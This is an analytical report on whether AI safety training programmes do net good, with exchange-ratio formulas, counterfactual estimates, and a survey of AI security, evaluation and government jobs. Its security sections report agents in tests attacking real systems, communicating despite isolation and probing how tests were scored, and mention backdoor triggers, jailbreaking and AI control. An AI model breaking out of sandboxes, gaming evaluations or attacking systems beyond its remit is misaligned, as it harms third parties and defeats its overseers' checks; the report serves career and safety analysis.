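These numbers don't show whether the programme does more good than harm, because an extra safety researcher may matter much more or much less than an extra capabilities researcher. The exchange ratio expresses this difference as the number of added capabilities researchers whose harm one added safety researcher is thought to offset.

In 2023, Kidd put the ratio between 5 and 10, because most capabilities researchers worked on things with little bearing on dangerous AI, such as image generation, and safety research still had many easy problems left to solve. The 2026 comment put it closer to 100 without explaining the increase, though it also called 10 a reasonable guess.

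Another commenter used made-up numbers to argue that a programme could do good even if many of its graduates went into capabilities. In the example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1 (10,500 to 1,500), which the commenter considered a clear improvement.

The argument assumes that only the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers matters, which is true in one simple model. Suppose AI becomes dangerous after a fixed amount of capabilities work, and safety depends on how much safety work people have finished by then. The extra capabilities researchers shorten the time available by about 5%, but the safety field is 50% larger, so it still gets about 43% more done. In this model, one extra safety researcher offsets ten extra capabilities researchers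 at the starting numbers, because the safety field is a tenth of the size.

More generally, if *N*ₛ and *N*꜀ are the numbers of safety and capabilities researchers, the exchange ratio is

*v* = (*e*ₛ / *e*꜀) × (*N*꜀ / *N*ₛ)

where *e*ₛ is the percentage by which safety research speeds up when its workforce grows by 1%, and *e*꜀ is the same for capabilities. With ten capabilities researchers per safety researcher, an exchange ratio of 100 requires safety research to respond ten times as strongly to extra people. That isn't absurd, since progress in capabilities also depends heavily on computing power. But safety research doesn't grow in proportion to its workforce either. When Kidd tried to calculate how many people the field needs, a reader replied that nine women can't make a baby in one month. Some research has to happen in sequence, however many people are available.

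The formula also implies that the exchange ratio falls as the safety field catches up. After the commenter's 500 people join each side, an extra safety researcher offsets seven capabilities researchers instead of ten. Kidd's estimate rose while the safety field was growing quickly, so something else must have changed a lot, such as the size of the capabilities workforce or Kidd's view of how much each member contributes.

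The model leaves out everything that takes calendar time, such as passing laws or negotiating a treaty. If dangerous AI were ten years away, making it arrive 5% sooner would give governments about six months less for this work, even if safety researchers made up for the lost time in the laboratory. People who think safety depends mainly on slowing AI down will therefore care about absolute speed and won't be reassured by the improvement from ten-to-one to seven-to-one.

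Another problem is that Kidd compared a typical MATS fellow with the median capabilities researcher, who may be improving image generators at a university. MATS alumni who go into capabilities are unlikely to be typical, since at least two have worked on pretraining at Anthropic. One such person could do many times the harm of the median researcher.

### How many would have gone there anyway

A programme deserves credit or blame only for the careers it changed. BlueDot has made the clearest attempt to count the people it brought into safety. After its 2022 course, 105 people moved into safety work, of whom 20 had shown no interest in a safety career when they applied. Some had planned a different career, and the rest had no plans. BlueDot compared these plans with what they went on to do, read their survey answers, and concluded that the course had made the difference. It says in one place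 that this was true of "most of the 20" and in another that it was true of all of them. If it was all 20, the course accounts for 16% of the 123 alumni in safety work.

Even 16% could be too high. The 20 people made their original plans in January 2022, and ChatGPT came out that November. Many people who had never thought about AI safety became interested in it over the next year, and some of the 20 might have done so without taking any course.

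But the figure excludes any benefit to the other 85 people, who already wanted to work in safety. BlueDot says the course helped them find jobs sooner and do them better. If it saved each of them six months, that would add about 42 years of safety work, about as much as the 20 would do in two years. Counting time saved as well as careers changed could double the benefit over that period.

A 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving suggests that training is often not what first draws people into the field. It asked 329 people, most of whom worked on catastrophic risks or were likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. According to Bergal, 82 named a university group and 66 named 80,000 Hours, while six named MATS and five named BlueDot's online course. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small, so it probably understates the influence of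 training programmes now. It also recruited respondents partly through organisations that do this kind of work.

There is no estimate of how many people safety training adds to the capabilities workforce. Kidd argued in 2023 that most MATS fellows would have ended up in AI anyway, because the typical fellow was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. By early 2026 about 20% of fellows had no bachelor's degree, so the argument is a little weaker now. The same reasoning also suggests that MATS's benefits are smaller than they appear. Kidd has said that, without such programmes, junior researchers would apply for funding and move to a research hub in the hope of finding a mentor. If so, many fellows would have tried to do safety work anyway, and the programme mainly made them faster and better at it.

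### Calculating the net effect

These pieces fit into a simple formula:

Net effect = *S* × *a* × *v* − *C* × *b*

*S* is the number of graduates working in safety, and *a* is the share of them who are there because of the programme. *C* and *b* are the same figures for capabilities work. The exchange ratio is *v*. A result of +10 means the programme does as much good as preventing ten people from working on capabilities.

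If 80 of a programme's 100 graduates work in safety and 10 in capabilities, and *a* is BlueDot's 16%, the programme has added 12.8 people to safety. If *b* is 0.5, it has also added five to capabilities. It breaks even if each added safety researcher offsets about 0.39 (5 ÷ 12.8) of a capabilities researcher. Kidd's lower estimate from 2023 is about 13 times that.

Since the value of *b* is a guess, the table shows the whole range from one in ten to everyone.

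| Share in capabilities because of the programme (*b*) | Break-even exchange ratio | Net effect if *v* = 10 | If *v* = 1 | If *v* = 0 | If *v* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | +127 | +12 | −1 | −14 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | +126 | +10 | −2.5 | −15 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | +123 | +8 | −5 | −18 |
| 1 | 0.78 | +118 | +3 | −10 | −23 |

Even if the programme were responsible for every graduate who works in capabilities, it would break even at an exchange ratio below one. If safety work achieves nothing, the programme is slightly harmful. If safety work is itself harmful (*v* is negative), most of the harm comes from graduates who got safety jobs. With *v* at −1 and *b* at 0.5, they account for about 13 of the 18 points lost.

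Some of the inputs could be badly wrong, though. The figure for *a* comes from an introductory course, while the figures for *S* and *C* come from a selective fellowship, which might have changed fewer or more careers. The formula also assumes that every added person increases the total amount of work done. If three-quarters of those added to safety took jobs that equally good candidates would have had, the break-even ratio would rise to about 1.6. People also displace equally good candidates in capabilities, but probably less often, if 80,000 Hours is right that frontier companies are short of talent.

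The biggest risk to the result is that the capabilities graduates are far from typical. Suppose all ten joined pretraining teams at frontier companies, and each did 60 times as much harm as the median capabilities researcher, as in the earlier comparison of a pretraining team with conference authors. The break-even ratio, measured in median researchers, would then be about 23. Kidd's 2023 estimate of 5 to 10 would be too low to justify the programme, but the 2026 estimate of 100 would still be enough. This assumption is deliberately harsh, since some of the ten would have less influential jobs. Still, a low number of capabilities graduates is reassuring only if their jobs are fairly ordinary.

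The formula also doesn't account for people who would have done capabilities work if the programme hadn't brought them into safety. Their move helps even if their safety research fails. If one in five of the people brought into safety were in this group, the break-even ratio would fall from 0.39 to about 0.19. If two in five were, the programme would do slightly more good than harm even if safety work were worthless.

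Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help here too. If those applicants had gone into capabilities work more often than the fellows, the fellowship would be keeping people out of capabilities overall, and *b* would in effect be negative.

### When safety work speeds up AI

The calculation depends most on whether safety work has positive value. Many critics say safety research tends to make AI more useful and so speeds up its development. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped make ChatGPT possible.

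Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that he was evenly split on whether this method had been a mistake. He thought that someone else would soon have invented it, and that the safety field was too small to have gained much if ChatGPT had come a year or two later. Later research on controlling untrustworthy models also needed models good enough to study.

That is a reasonable defence of what happened in 2022, but it becomes less convincing as the field grows. If losing a year mattered little then because few people could use it, losing a year matters more now. Training programmes have helped the field grow, so their success makes any further speeding up of AI more harmful.

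The plan Kidd described as the field's main strategy carries a similar risk. Researchers would build AI systems just capable enough to do much of the remaining safety research, and these would speed up safety more than capabilities. Podcast host Nathan Labenz said this sounded uncomfortably close to AI that improves itself. A graduate who builds an automated safety researcher may have done most of the work of building an automated capabilities researcher. That graduate's exchange ratio could be very high or well below zero, depending on who uses the system and for what.

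A commenter under Bergal's post made the objection more broadly, arguing that much safety research makes today's models reliable enough to sell without showing how to control systems far more intelligent than people. On this view, if companies use each improvement to release a more powerful model, the research helps them continue doing so without solving the most important problem. The commenter thought that people doing this work should count as capabilities researchers. The commenter no longer held the most extreme version of this view, but knew people who did.

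Suppose that half of the safety graduates do work as harmful as an ordinary capabilities job, and the other half do useful work. Each graduate in the useful half would then have to offset about 1.8 capabilities researchers for the programme to break even. That is more than four times the original figure, but still well below Kidd's estimates. The objection defeats the case for training only if harmful safety work is much more common than this, or much more harmful than an ordinary capabilities job.

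Other commenters thought that most safety research was useless. One said the same of research in any field, and expected most of the good to come from helping people understand the dangers, or from building tools that help governments and companies cooperate. Even if most research is useless, the average exchange ratio need not be low, because a few very valuable people can make up for many who achieve nothing. But a programme's effect may then depend on a handful of its graduates, and counting job titles won't identify them.

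Another commenter expected about half of those starting in AI safety over the following year never to catch up with AI systems in research ability. That would roughly halve the value of adding new safety researchers. But the same would presumably happen to new capabilities researchers, so it is unclear which way the exchange ratio would move.

### Did the safety movement create the companies?

The most serious accusation in the debate was about the founders of three AI companies, not graduates. One commenter wrote that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted from earlier efforts to get people to work on extreme risks from AI. The commenter argued that such efforts have probably done much more harm than good so far if those companies are counted among their results, but wasn't sure that they should be.

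Anthropic is the easiest case to recognise, since its founders left OpenAI partly over safety. No present-day fellowship can be responsible for any of the three, because all of them existed before MATS began in December 2021. The accusation is against the wider movement that MATS belongs to. It is still relevant to training, because a calculation based on typical graduates can miss the main effect. If one graduate in several thousand starts the next frontier company, that person could have a larger effect than all the others combined.

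Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts harms this broadly has to count benefits just as broadly. The same movement warned about AI for years, from evidently altruistic motives, and became one of the few sources people turn to for understanding the problem. Habryka thought this might outweigh the harm the companies did by speeding up AI, but he also found it quite plausible that the total effect had been negative.

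Bergal largely agreed with Habryka's reasoning but was more optimistic. Bergal argued that without the movement, AI would have arrived somewhat later, but the world would have understood the risks less and had less useful time to prepare. Bergal also argued that the companies hadn't sped AI up enough to take away much time that society would have used well.

Neither reply quite settles the matter. Taken as a whole, the movement may have done more good than harm, but it might have done better if it had warned about AI without helping to start any companies. But nobody in 2010 could easily have chosen that version, because the same arguments persuaded some people to study the danger and others to try to build AI first.

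Bergal's argument about the future is more convincing. When these companies began, few people took advanced AI seriously, so a small group of enthusiasts could have a large effect. AI now attracts enormous amounts of money and talent from people with no interest in catastrophic risk, so a training programme can speed up its development only a little. Bergal therefore expects most programmes to add far more to safety than to capabilities.

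The main defenders of training also have a stake in it. Kidd runs MATS, and Bergal's team funds MATS and BlueDot, among others. The team gave away over $150 million in 2025. The defenders' arguments are still worth considering, and they concede a good deal in several of them, but their stake is a reason to want figures that outsiders can check.

### Habryka's test

Habryka's main complaint was that people argue about this work as if it were all one thing. Habryka said that some of it is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, and that the bad kind undermines what the good kind has achieved. By Habryka's rough test, a programme is likely to do harm if it mostly sends people to places where incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power. It is likely to do good if it puts them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening, with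 some grounding in whether their beliefs are accurate. Habryka stressed that this was only the best short version of a distinction that didn't fit into a sentence.

The formula counts a researcher on a frontier company's safety team as a success, but under Habryka's test the result depends on what the company rewards. An independent evaluator or a journalist who covers AI would usually pass. By that standard, Anthropic's fellowship looks worse than its figures suggest, because fellows who join the company count against the program. The Tarbell fellowship, which trains journalists, looks better. MATS falls in between, because it sends people to frontier companies as well as to non-profits and governments.

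Judging a job by its incentives is practical because they are visible before a graduate takes it, while the effects of research may not be clear for years. This test also identifies people whose work shifts gradually from safety to capabilities without a change of job title.

The test is less useful where a job offers both influence and a chance to inform others. A government adviser may help ministers understand AI and also gain personal power, and someone on a company's safety team may publish research that outsiders rely on. The test also gives little weight to what people do in their jobs. A security engineer who stops thieves from copying a dangerous model works for a company with bad incentives by Habryka's standard, but could still prevent a disaster. Applied strictly, the test would keep safety-minded people out of companies that will train powerful models whether or not they join.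 Whether that would be a loss depends on how much such people can change from inside, and so far there is little evidence that they can change much.

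## AI security and model evaluation jobs

Model evaluation is probably an easier move for a safety trainee than AI security. Safety programmes teach people to test models, whereas security employers mostly want years of experience that no fellowship provides. Security has far more vacancies, but most have little to do with severe risks from AI.

### What the work involves

People in AI security protect models, and the computers they run on, from theft, tampering and misuse. The main target is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. Attackers can also slip examples into the training data so that a particular phrase later triggers harmful behaviour, or trick a finished model into ignoring its safeguards, which is called jailbreaking. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* also covers AI control, in which researchers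 use monitoring and restricted access to stop a model from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned.

Evaluators test, for example, whether a model can break into a network unaided and whether it tends to lie to the people overseeing it. AI security and model evaluation overlap in red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* is one such job, on a small team that studies what advanced systems can do and builds defences.

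METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, advertises jobs in both fields. Its *Platform Engineer, Application Security* looks after the system on which METR runs AI agents, including early versions of unreleased models. These agents write and run their own code on tasks lasting several days, and the engineer builds the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that contain them. In an ordinary week the engineer might also review colleagues' code, fix known vulnerabilities and remove permissions that a person or an agent no longer needs.

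A *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* at METR runs models on tasks and reads the transcripts closely for errors, such as a model failing a task only because the test was broken. The evaluator then graphs the results, writes up the findings for companies, regulators or the public, and improves the software for future evaluations. METR may run many evaluations at once, so the job also involves a lot of project management.

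METR's evaluations are moving closer to alignment research. Its best-known measure is the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The latest models are almost too capable for it to measure. METR is working on a new version, and has also begun to measure how models tend to behave and how easily people can monitor them.

### Who hires

Frontier AI companies employ people in both AI security and model evaluation. The best-known outside evaluators are METR and Apollo Research, along with government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute. For security, 80,000 Hours also recommends Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control, and Irregular, a company that tests how well frontier models carry out cyberattacks.

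Many other security jobs are at ordinary businesses that use AI. McMurray's *The AI security specialists on $200k salaries in banks* quotes a headhunter who says each bank has at least five to ten openings for securing AI agents. Banks struggle to fill them because specialists prefer to join or start small consultancies, which can pay up to four times as much. The headhunter also says these consultancies "sound like BS", so a trainee may want to check whether anyone there could teach them much.

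Companies can become more worried about security without creating security jobs. In *'Nobody's Ready'*, Holmes describes how the head of Atomicwork, a software start-up, responded to a series of incidents by telling about 30 software engineers to drop everything and work on security.

### Vacancies

The number of vacancies depends heavily on what counts as an AI security job. SANS Institute (2026), a security training company, screened 10,643 job postings and identified ten AI security roles. Employers were advertising only four of these roles under distinct titles, such as AI red team engineer. Five were existing security jobs with AI duties added, and no employer had yet given the tenth a title.

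*AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (Geller, 2026) cites SANS data showing that businesses are seeking hundreds of specialists. But ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* reports that SANS found thousands of vacancies in UK listings on LinkedIn. The larger figure probably includes ordinary security jobs that mention AI. SANS also benefits if demand looks strong, because its guide recommends one of its own courses for each role.

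The wider security job market has shrunk in the United States. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counts 235,786 postings in the first nine months of the year, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Only 9.5% were entry-level.

Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* reports stronger demand in the G7 countries, with growth of 9.5% in the six months to March 2026. The share of postings requiring AI skills rose to 28.5%, from 14.2% a year earlier. The two sets of figures cover different periods and countries, so they don't necessarily conflict. Neither is encouraging for beginners, as jobs with a junior title made up only 0.7% of the G7 postings.

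Offensive security, which involves testing systems by attacking them, is probably the closest match for a technical trainee. CyberSN puts it at 4.6% of US postings, or about 10,800 in nine months. Of these, 23.3% mention AI and 10.4% are entry-level. If entry-level postings mention AI as often as the rest, about 260 were entry-level and mentioned AI. Safety programmes expected to train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026, and any who applied for these jobs would compete with other newcomers to security.

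Beginners have better odds in governance, risk and compliance, where people write security policies and check that an organisation follows them. About 8,400 postings in this field were entry-level. The work suits a governance fellow better than someone who has spent three months studying a model's internals.

### Pay

The table compares pay at METR and Anthropic with pay elsewhere. The Anthropic figures come from the company's *Security Labs Engineer* and *Offensive Security Research Engineer, Safeguards*, the bank figures from McMurray, and the general market figures from ITPro.

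| Job | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| METR, security engineer | $328,000–$579,000 |
| METR, evaluator | $286,000–$503,000 |
| Anthropic, Security Labs engineer | $405,000–$485,000 |
| Anthropic, offensive security researcher | $320,000–$405,000 |
| Morgan Stanley, agentic cybersecurity engineer, Baltimore | Up to $195,000 |
| JPMorgan, lead cybersecurity architect, Chicago | $185,000 |
| General market, AI red team specialist | Up to $220,000 |
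| General market, AI security engineer | About $185,000 on average |

METR, a non-profit evaluator, therefore pays much more than a bank, and its lowest evaluation salary is not far below $350,000, the starting point for Anthropic's recent alignment and pretraining salaries. A trainee who can get a job at METR doesn't need to join a frontier company for the money. Visas may also be less of an obstacle, because METR says it can probably sponsor a US work visa that is exempt from the annual cap.

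### What trainees have and what they lack

Someone who has finished ARENA or a technical fellowship can usually run models, design a test and interpret the results, which covers much of an evaluator's job. MATS found that frontier companies, which fill many engineering posts internally, will consider outsiders with expertise in evaluating language models for safety research. METR sets no minimum years of experience for its evaluation job, but it requires strong engineers who can navigate unfamiliar systems, trace faults from logs and speed up slow code.

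Many trainees lack experience with production code, which has to keep working for years while many people change it. They have written only research code, which a few people use for a few months. The employers MATS interviewed suggested giving fellows a large shared codebase to work on. Trainees can get similar practice by contributing to open-source evaluation software. Apollo Research's *An Opinionated Evals Reading List* is a free introduction to evaluation research.

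Trainees moving into security have one advantage, which is their hands-on experience with AI agents. When Cisco asked 8,000 security leaders what was hardest to find in entry-level candidates, 49% named this experience, Help Net Security reports. But 48% named technical depth in security, which safety programmes barely teach.

A security engineer has to understand networks well enough to stop an intruder on one machine from reaching the others, and operating systems well enough to notice a program doing something it shouldn't. For a senior software security job, Anthropic looks for people who have controlled traffic inside large networks and built monitoring at the level of the kernel, the core of an operating system.

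Incident response, which means working out what an intruder has done, shutting them out and repairing the damage, may be the hardest skill to learn from a course. People traditionally learned the basics in junior jobs, by sorting through alerts and writing reports, but AI now does much of that work. *Hiring for the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) cites a survey by ISC2, a professional body, in which 56% of security professionals said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff over the past year. Kam Karaji, who runs cybersecurity for the National Football League, told Coker that the routine work was boring but taught people how systems behave and how attackers think. Trainees may therefore struggle to find the junior jobs that would teach them incident response.

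METR's security job requires at least seven years' experience, which can include software development. A fellow who worked as a software engineer for that long could qualify, but most MATS fellows could not, because their median age is 27.

80,000 Hours thinks most people would find it much easier to learn enough about AI than about security, so it prefers to recruit experienced security professionals. It advises people early in their careers to quickly become experts in something narrow, such as one AI control technique. This is good advice for safety trainees, because AI control experiments rely on skills they already have, such as building agents and designing tests. Research projects helped the researcher in *Retrospective* move into AI security and helped Jay Bailey move into evaluation.

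Trainees can also show their ability without an employer. For its offensive security job, Anthropic values candidates who have reported vulnerabilities or won bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who find flaws in their software. But AI tools now find so many bugs that finding one may impress employers less than it used to.

### Courses and fellowships

The course that best fits a safety trainee's needs ran in London in August 2025. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* (2025) describes a free four-week programme for AI safety researchers and engineers who understood machine learning but were new to security. Participants began each day with a lecture or a close look at a famous vulnerability, then did exercises in pairs. They covered networks and cryptography, then the security of AI hardware and software, and finally attacks on models. In the last week they might build a defence,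 reproduce a well-known cyberattack in a controlled setting, or try to break into a system with its owner's permission.

The organisers designed the next bootcamp for a different group, primarily experienced security professionals, who would learn the basics of AI beforehand. It lasted seven days in April 2026 and had room for 10 to 12 people (*AI Security Bootcamp Singapore call for applications*). This fits 80,000 Hours' view that security professionals are the easier group to retrain. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists another bootcamp, in San Francisco in January 2027, and M3, a new paid fellowship for senior security professionals.

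Beginners still have some options. AI Security Forum has a bootcamp that doesn't require a security background, although it expects most participants to be comfortable with coding, basic networking or a command line. 80,000 Hours suggests the ERA fellowship for learning about a specific security problem. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division has advertised for an early-career AI security researcher on the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. This is one of the few openings that don't require seniority or a long record in security.

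A few weeks of training can teach someone to carry out common attacks and talk to security engineers, but it can't replace years of defending real systems. Nobody seems to have published how many safety trainees get security jobs after these courses.

### Why employers want both kinds of knowledge

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Securing the test required people who could isolate the agents properly and anticipate why they would try to get out.

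Anthropic had similar problems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, which was a security failure. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation. They then discounted evidence that the systems were real, which was an alignment failure.

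Few people have expertise in both AI safety and security, according to Joe, the name used by an OpenAI safety researcher quoted in *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps* (Forlini, 2026). Joe said safety researchers know how models deceive their evaluators, while security professionals have spent years learning to think like attackers. Joe thought security professionals knew very little about training, evaluation or how groups of agents behave, and feared that the divide would "cause great harm to the world". This is one person's opinion, but METR's hiring supports it. METR wants more security staff partly because it expects growing pressure from "external actors and internal agents".

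The incidents are less directly relevant to most businesses, which don't test frontier models' hacking abilities. But security executives interviewed for *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) concluded that businesses can't rely on the safeguards an AI company builds in. That gives businesses a reason to hire people who understand agents, though often for fairly ordinary security work.

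### When the job reduces severe risk

An applicant can ask what would happen if the work went badly, and whether the employer would pay for it anyway. If METR's security engineer makes a serious mistake, an unreleased model could escape from a test, or a thief could copy confidential information about it. The job is safety work under the definition used here because its main aim is to prevent such harm and keep independent testing possible.

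An agentic cybersecurity engineer at Morgan Stanley is a reasonable example of ordinary corporate security. A failure could cost the bank and its customers a lot of money, but the bank has strong reasons to protect itself, and regulators watch it closely. 80,000 Hours describes many AI security jobs as "conventional cybersecurity with AI tools", which it considers useful but much less neglected. Such a job can still build career capital for someone who wants to protect model weights later. The main drawback is that a trainee who needs seven years of experience may not have it until after the most dangerous models have arrived.

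*The AI infrastructure security shortlist* names three areas in which security skills matter for transformative AI: securing AI and computing power against hostile people, securing systems against rogue AI, and responding to AI's own hacking abilities. The third is the hardest to separate from ordinary security, because someone who defends a power grid from AI-assisted attacks may prevent a disaster without working on a model.

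Jobs at a frontier company need the same scrutiny. Protecting the weights of its best model keeps them from criminals and hostile states, but it also protects the company's commercial lead. The security benefit probably matters more, because a theft would give a dangerous model to someone with no interest in safeguards. An engineer who secures the company's billing system has a much weaker claim to be doing safety work.

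Some evaluation jobs bear directly on severe risk, such as testing whether a model can evade its monitors, while others do not, such as testing whether a shop's chatbot quotes the right refund policy. Even tests with a serious purpose may measure little. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* argues that people do much of this work because they feel something must be done. The first criterion it proposes is that a test should measure something researchers can study rigorously. A model's effect on the economy is hard to study this way because it depends on far more than the model.

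### Whether evaluators lend companies credibility

Some critics think even good evaluations do harm. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns to ban superintelligence, argues that outside evaluators make AI companies look more responsible than they are. Companies decide which models evaluators can test, when, and under what confidentiality terms. The adviser says insiders admitted they couldn't criticise companies publicly without risking their access. Evaluators and AI companies also recruit from each other, so an evaluator may be judging a future employer.

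The adviser's deeper objection is that evaluation lets companies continue until someone else demonstrates a danger. In the adviser's view, if experts think a technology might kill everyone, its makers should have to show that it is safe. The adviser also argues that the tests achieve little without laws that force companies to act on the results.

METR has conceded that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not count as an audit, because the work was confidential and nobody formally expected it to affect release decisions. In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported that METR seemed to have had no special access to models since the first half of 2023.

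Access has since improved. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning for METR's first Frontier Risk Report. However, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR published, so readers can't be sure they saw the most damaging material.

Commenters on the ControlAI adviser's post replied that relevant laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators had helped get such laws passed. Lawmakers can also regulate more easily if competent testers are already available. One commenter compared this with American drug regulation, which took decades to require manufacturers to prove their products safe and effective. A disaster prompted the final change, but it built on earlier rules.

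This reply makes a persuasive case for having evaluators before there are strong laws, but it depends on the evaluators being ready when those laws arrive. METR acknowledges that it doesn't yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed that a formal regulatory role would require. Hiring more evaluators could help with that, but it would do less about companies' control over access. Changing that would probably take legislation.

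80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to disable a new model within days of its release. Officials cited national security. This also seems to weaken the claim that tests can't lead to action, though it is unclear whether an outside evaluation influenced the officials.

The objection applies to some employers much more than others. Before accepting an evaluation job, a trainee can ask who pays for the tests, whether the model's developer can block publication, and what the evaluator would do if a model seemed too dangerous to release. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to publish bad results may still help the developer's engineers fix problems, but the public shouldn't take its silence as a sign that a model is safe.

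## Government and policy jobs for technical trainees

Public institutes that test AI models are the most natural government employers for technical trainees, but by late 2026 the British and American institutes were advertising almost no technical posts. Think tanks and policy fellowships are the main alternative, though the best-known fellowship is extremely hard to get into. Technical specialists in government test models or check technical claims, while policy generalists draft rules, brief ministers and may change subject every few years.

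### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) recruits technical staff directly, and some of them, such as Jay Bailey, come from safety programmes. According to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, applicants for technical roles send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, and then have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders. AISI gives no timetable, but with up to six stages after the written application, the process probably takes weeks or months.

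AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for instance by having Commonwealth citizenship or EU settled status. A foreign trainee may therefore find it easier to join AISI as an engineer than as a policy adviser.

Security vetting can be a bigger obstacle. In *Expression of Interest*, the advert for its cyber and autonomous systems team, AISI requires a criminal record check and basic clearance, and strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorist check. That check usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and Developed Vetting, a much higher level, usually requires ten. Someone who came to London for a three-month fellowship could get a visa through AISI but not the clearance that some of its posts require.

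In late November 2026, AISI said on its careers page that it had no open technical roles, but it was advertising there for an engineer to look after its workplace technology.

### The American institute and its successors

The American equivalent is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "super intelligence".

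NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams and says that none is hiring. Much of the work would be familiar to a safety trainee. One team attacks AI agents to find weaknesses and studies how models cheat to get a high score, and another tests new models before release. CAISSI employs only US citizens, who work in person in Washington or San Francisco.

NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised the centre's last well-documented vacancy, for a research scientist, in December 2025. Applications were open for 25 days on the federal jobs website. NIST used direct-hire authority, a faster procedure for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Reviewers would read only the first two pages of a CV, and applicants had to give the months and weekly hours of each job to get credit for it. A fellow used to sending an academic CV could easily lose out by missing these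 requirements.

The centre's small budget may limit vacancies even when candidates are scarce. The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). At the top salary in the December advert, $10 million would pay for 51 people and nothing else. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

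Some people can work with CAISI without a federal job. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researcher arrangements, and one CAISI team takes part in the National Academies' research associateship programme, which takes applications in February and August. These placements are worth checking while CAISI isn't hiring.

Australia is building an institute too. Good Ancestors, a charity that has helped with recruitment, describes separate openings for research scientists and engineers, along with two senior leadership posts.

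### What public employers pay

| Employer and job | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| AISI, research scientist or engineer | £65,000–£145,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute, security post | £45,505–£51,465 |
| Anthropic, alignment research, London | £250,000–£270,000 |
| US centre, research scientist | $120,579–$195,200 |
| METR, evaluator | $286,000–$503,000 |
| Anthropic, alignment research, San Francisco | $350,000–$500,000 |

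AISI includes an allowance for technical talent in its salaries and contributes 28.97% of base salary to employees' pensions, but its best-paid researchers still earn a little over half of what Anthropic offers in London. The two-year post at The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, would have paid the least and had the most restrictive condition, eligibility for Developed Vetting.

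The gap is similar in the United States, where federal pay reaches a maximum of around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. But for an unplaced graduate, the comparison with other options matters more. The lowest salary in the American advert was about one and a half times the annualized MATS stipend.

### Brussels and the legislatures

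The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It has mostly recruited technical specialists on fixed-term contracts, which normally require EU citizenship. Outside experts can also influence the rules. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair in drafting the code of practice that explains how companies can comply with the Act, and his colleagues advised the Commission on which models and companies the Act covers.

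Technologists often start working in the US Congress through placement fellowships such as TechCongress and Horizon, which pay them to work in a legislator's office for a fixed period. The fellowships give people without political experience a way in, and the office gets expertise it might not be able to afford.

Legislators have many technical questions about AI. In its letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Britain's AI minister about the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Someone who has built agents and sandboxes can tell whether a minister's answer to such a letter makes sense.

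### Think tanks, fellowships and secondments

Think tanks need technical staff to turn test results into information governments can use. Luca Righetti's December 2025 report for GovAI is an example. Companies test whether their models help people make biological weapons, but officials can't tell from a test score how much more likely an attack has become.

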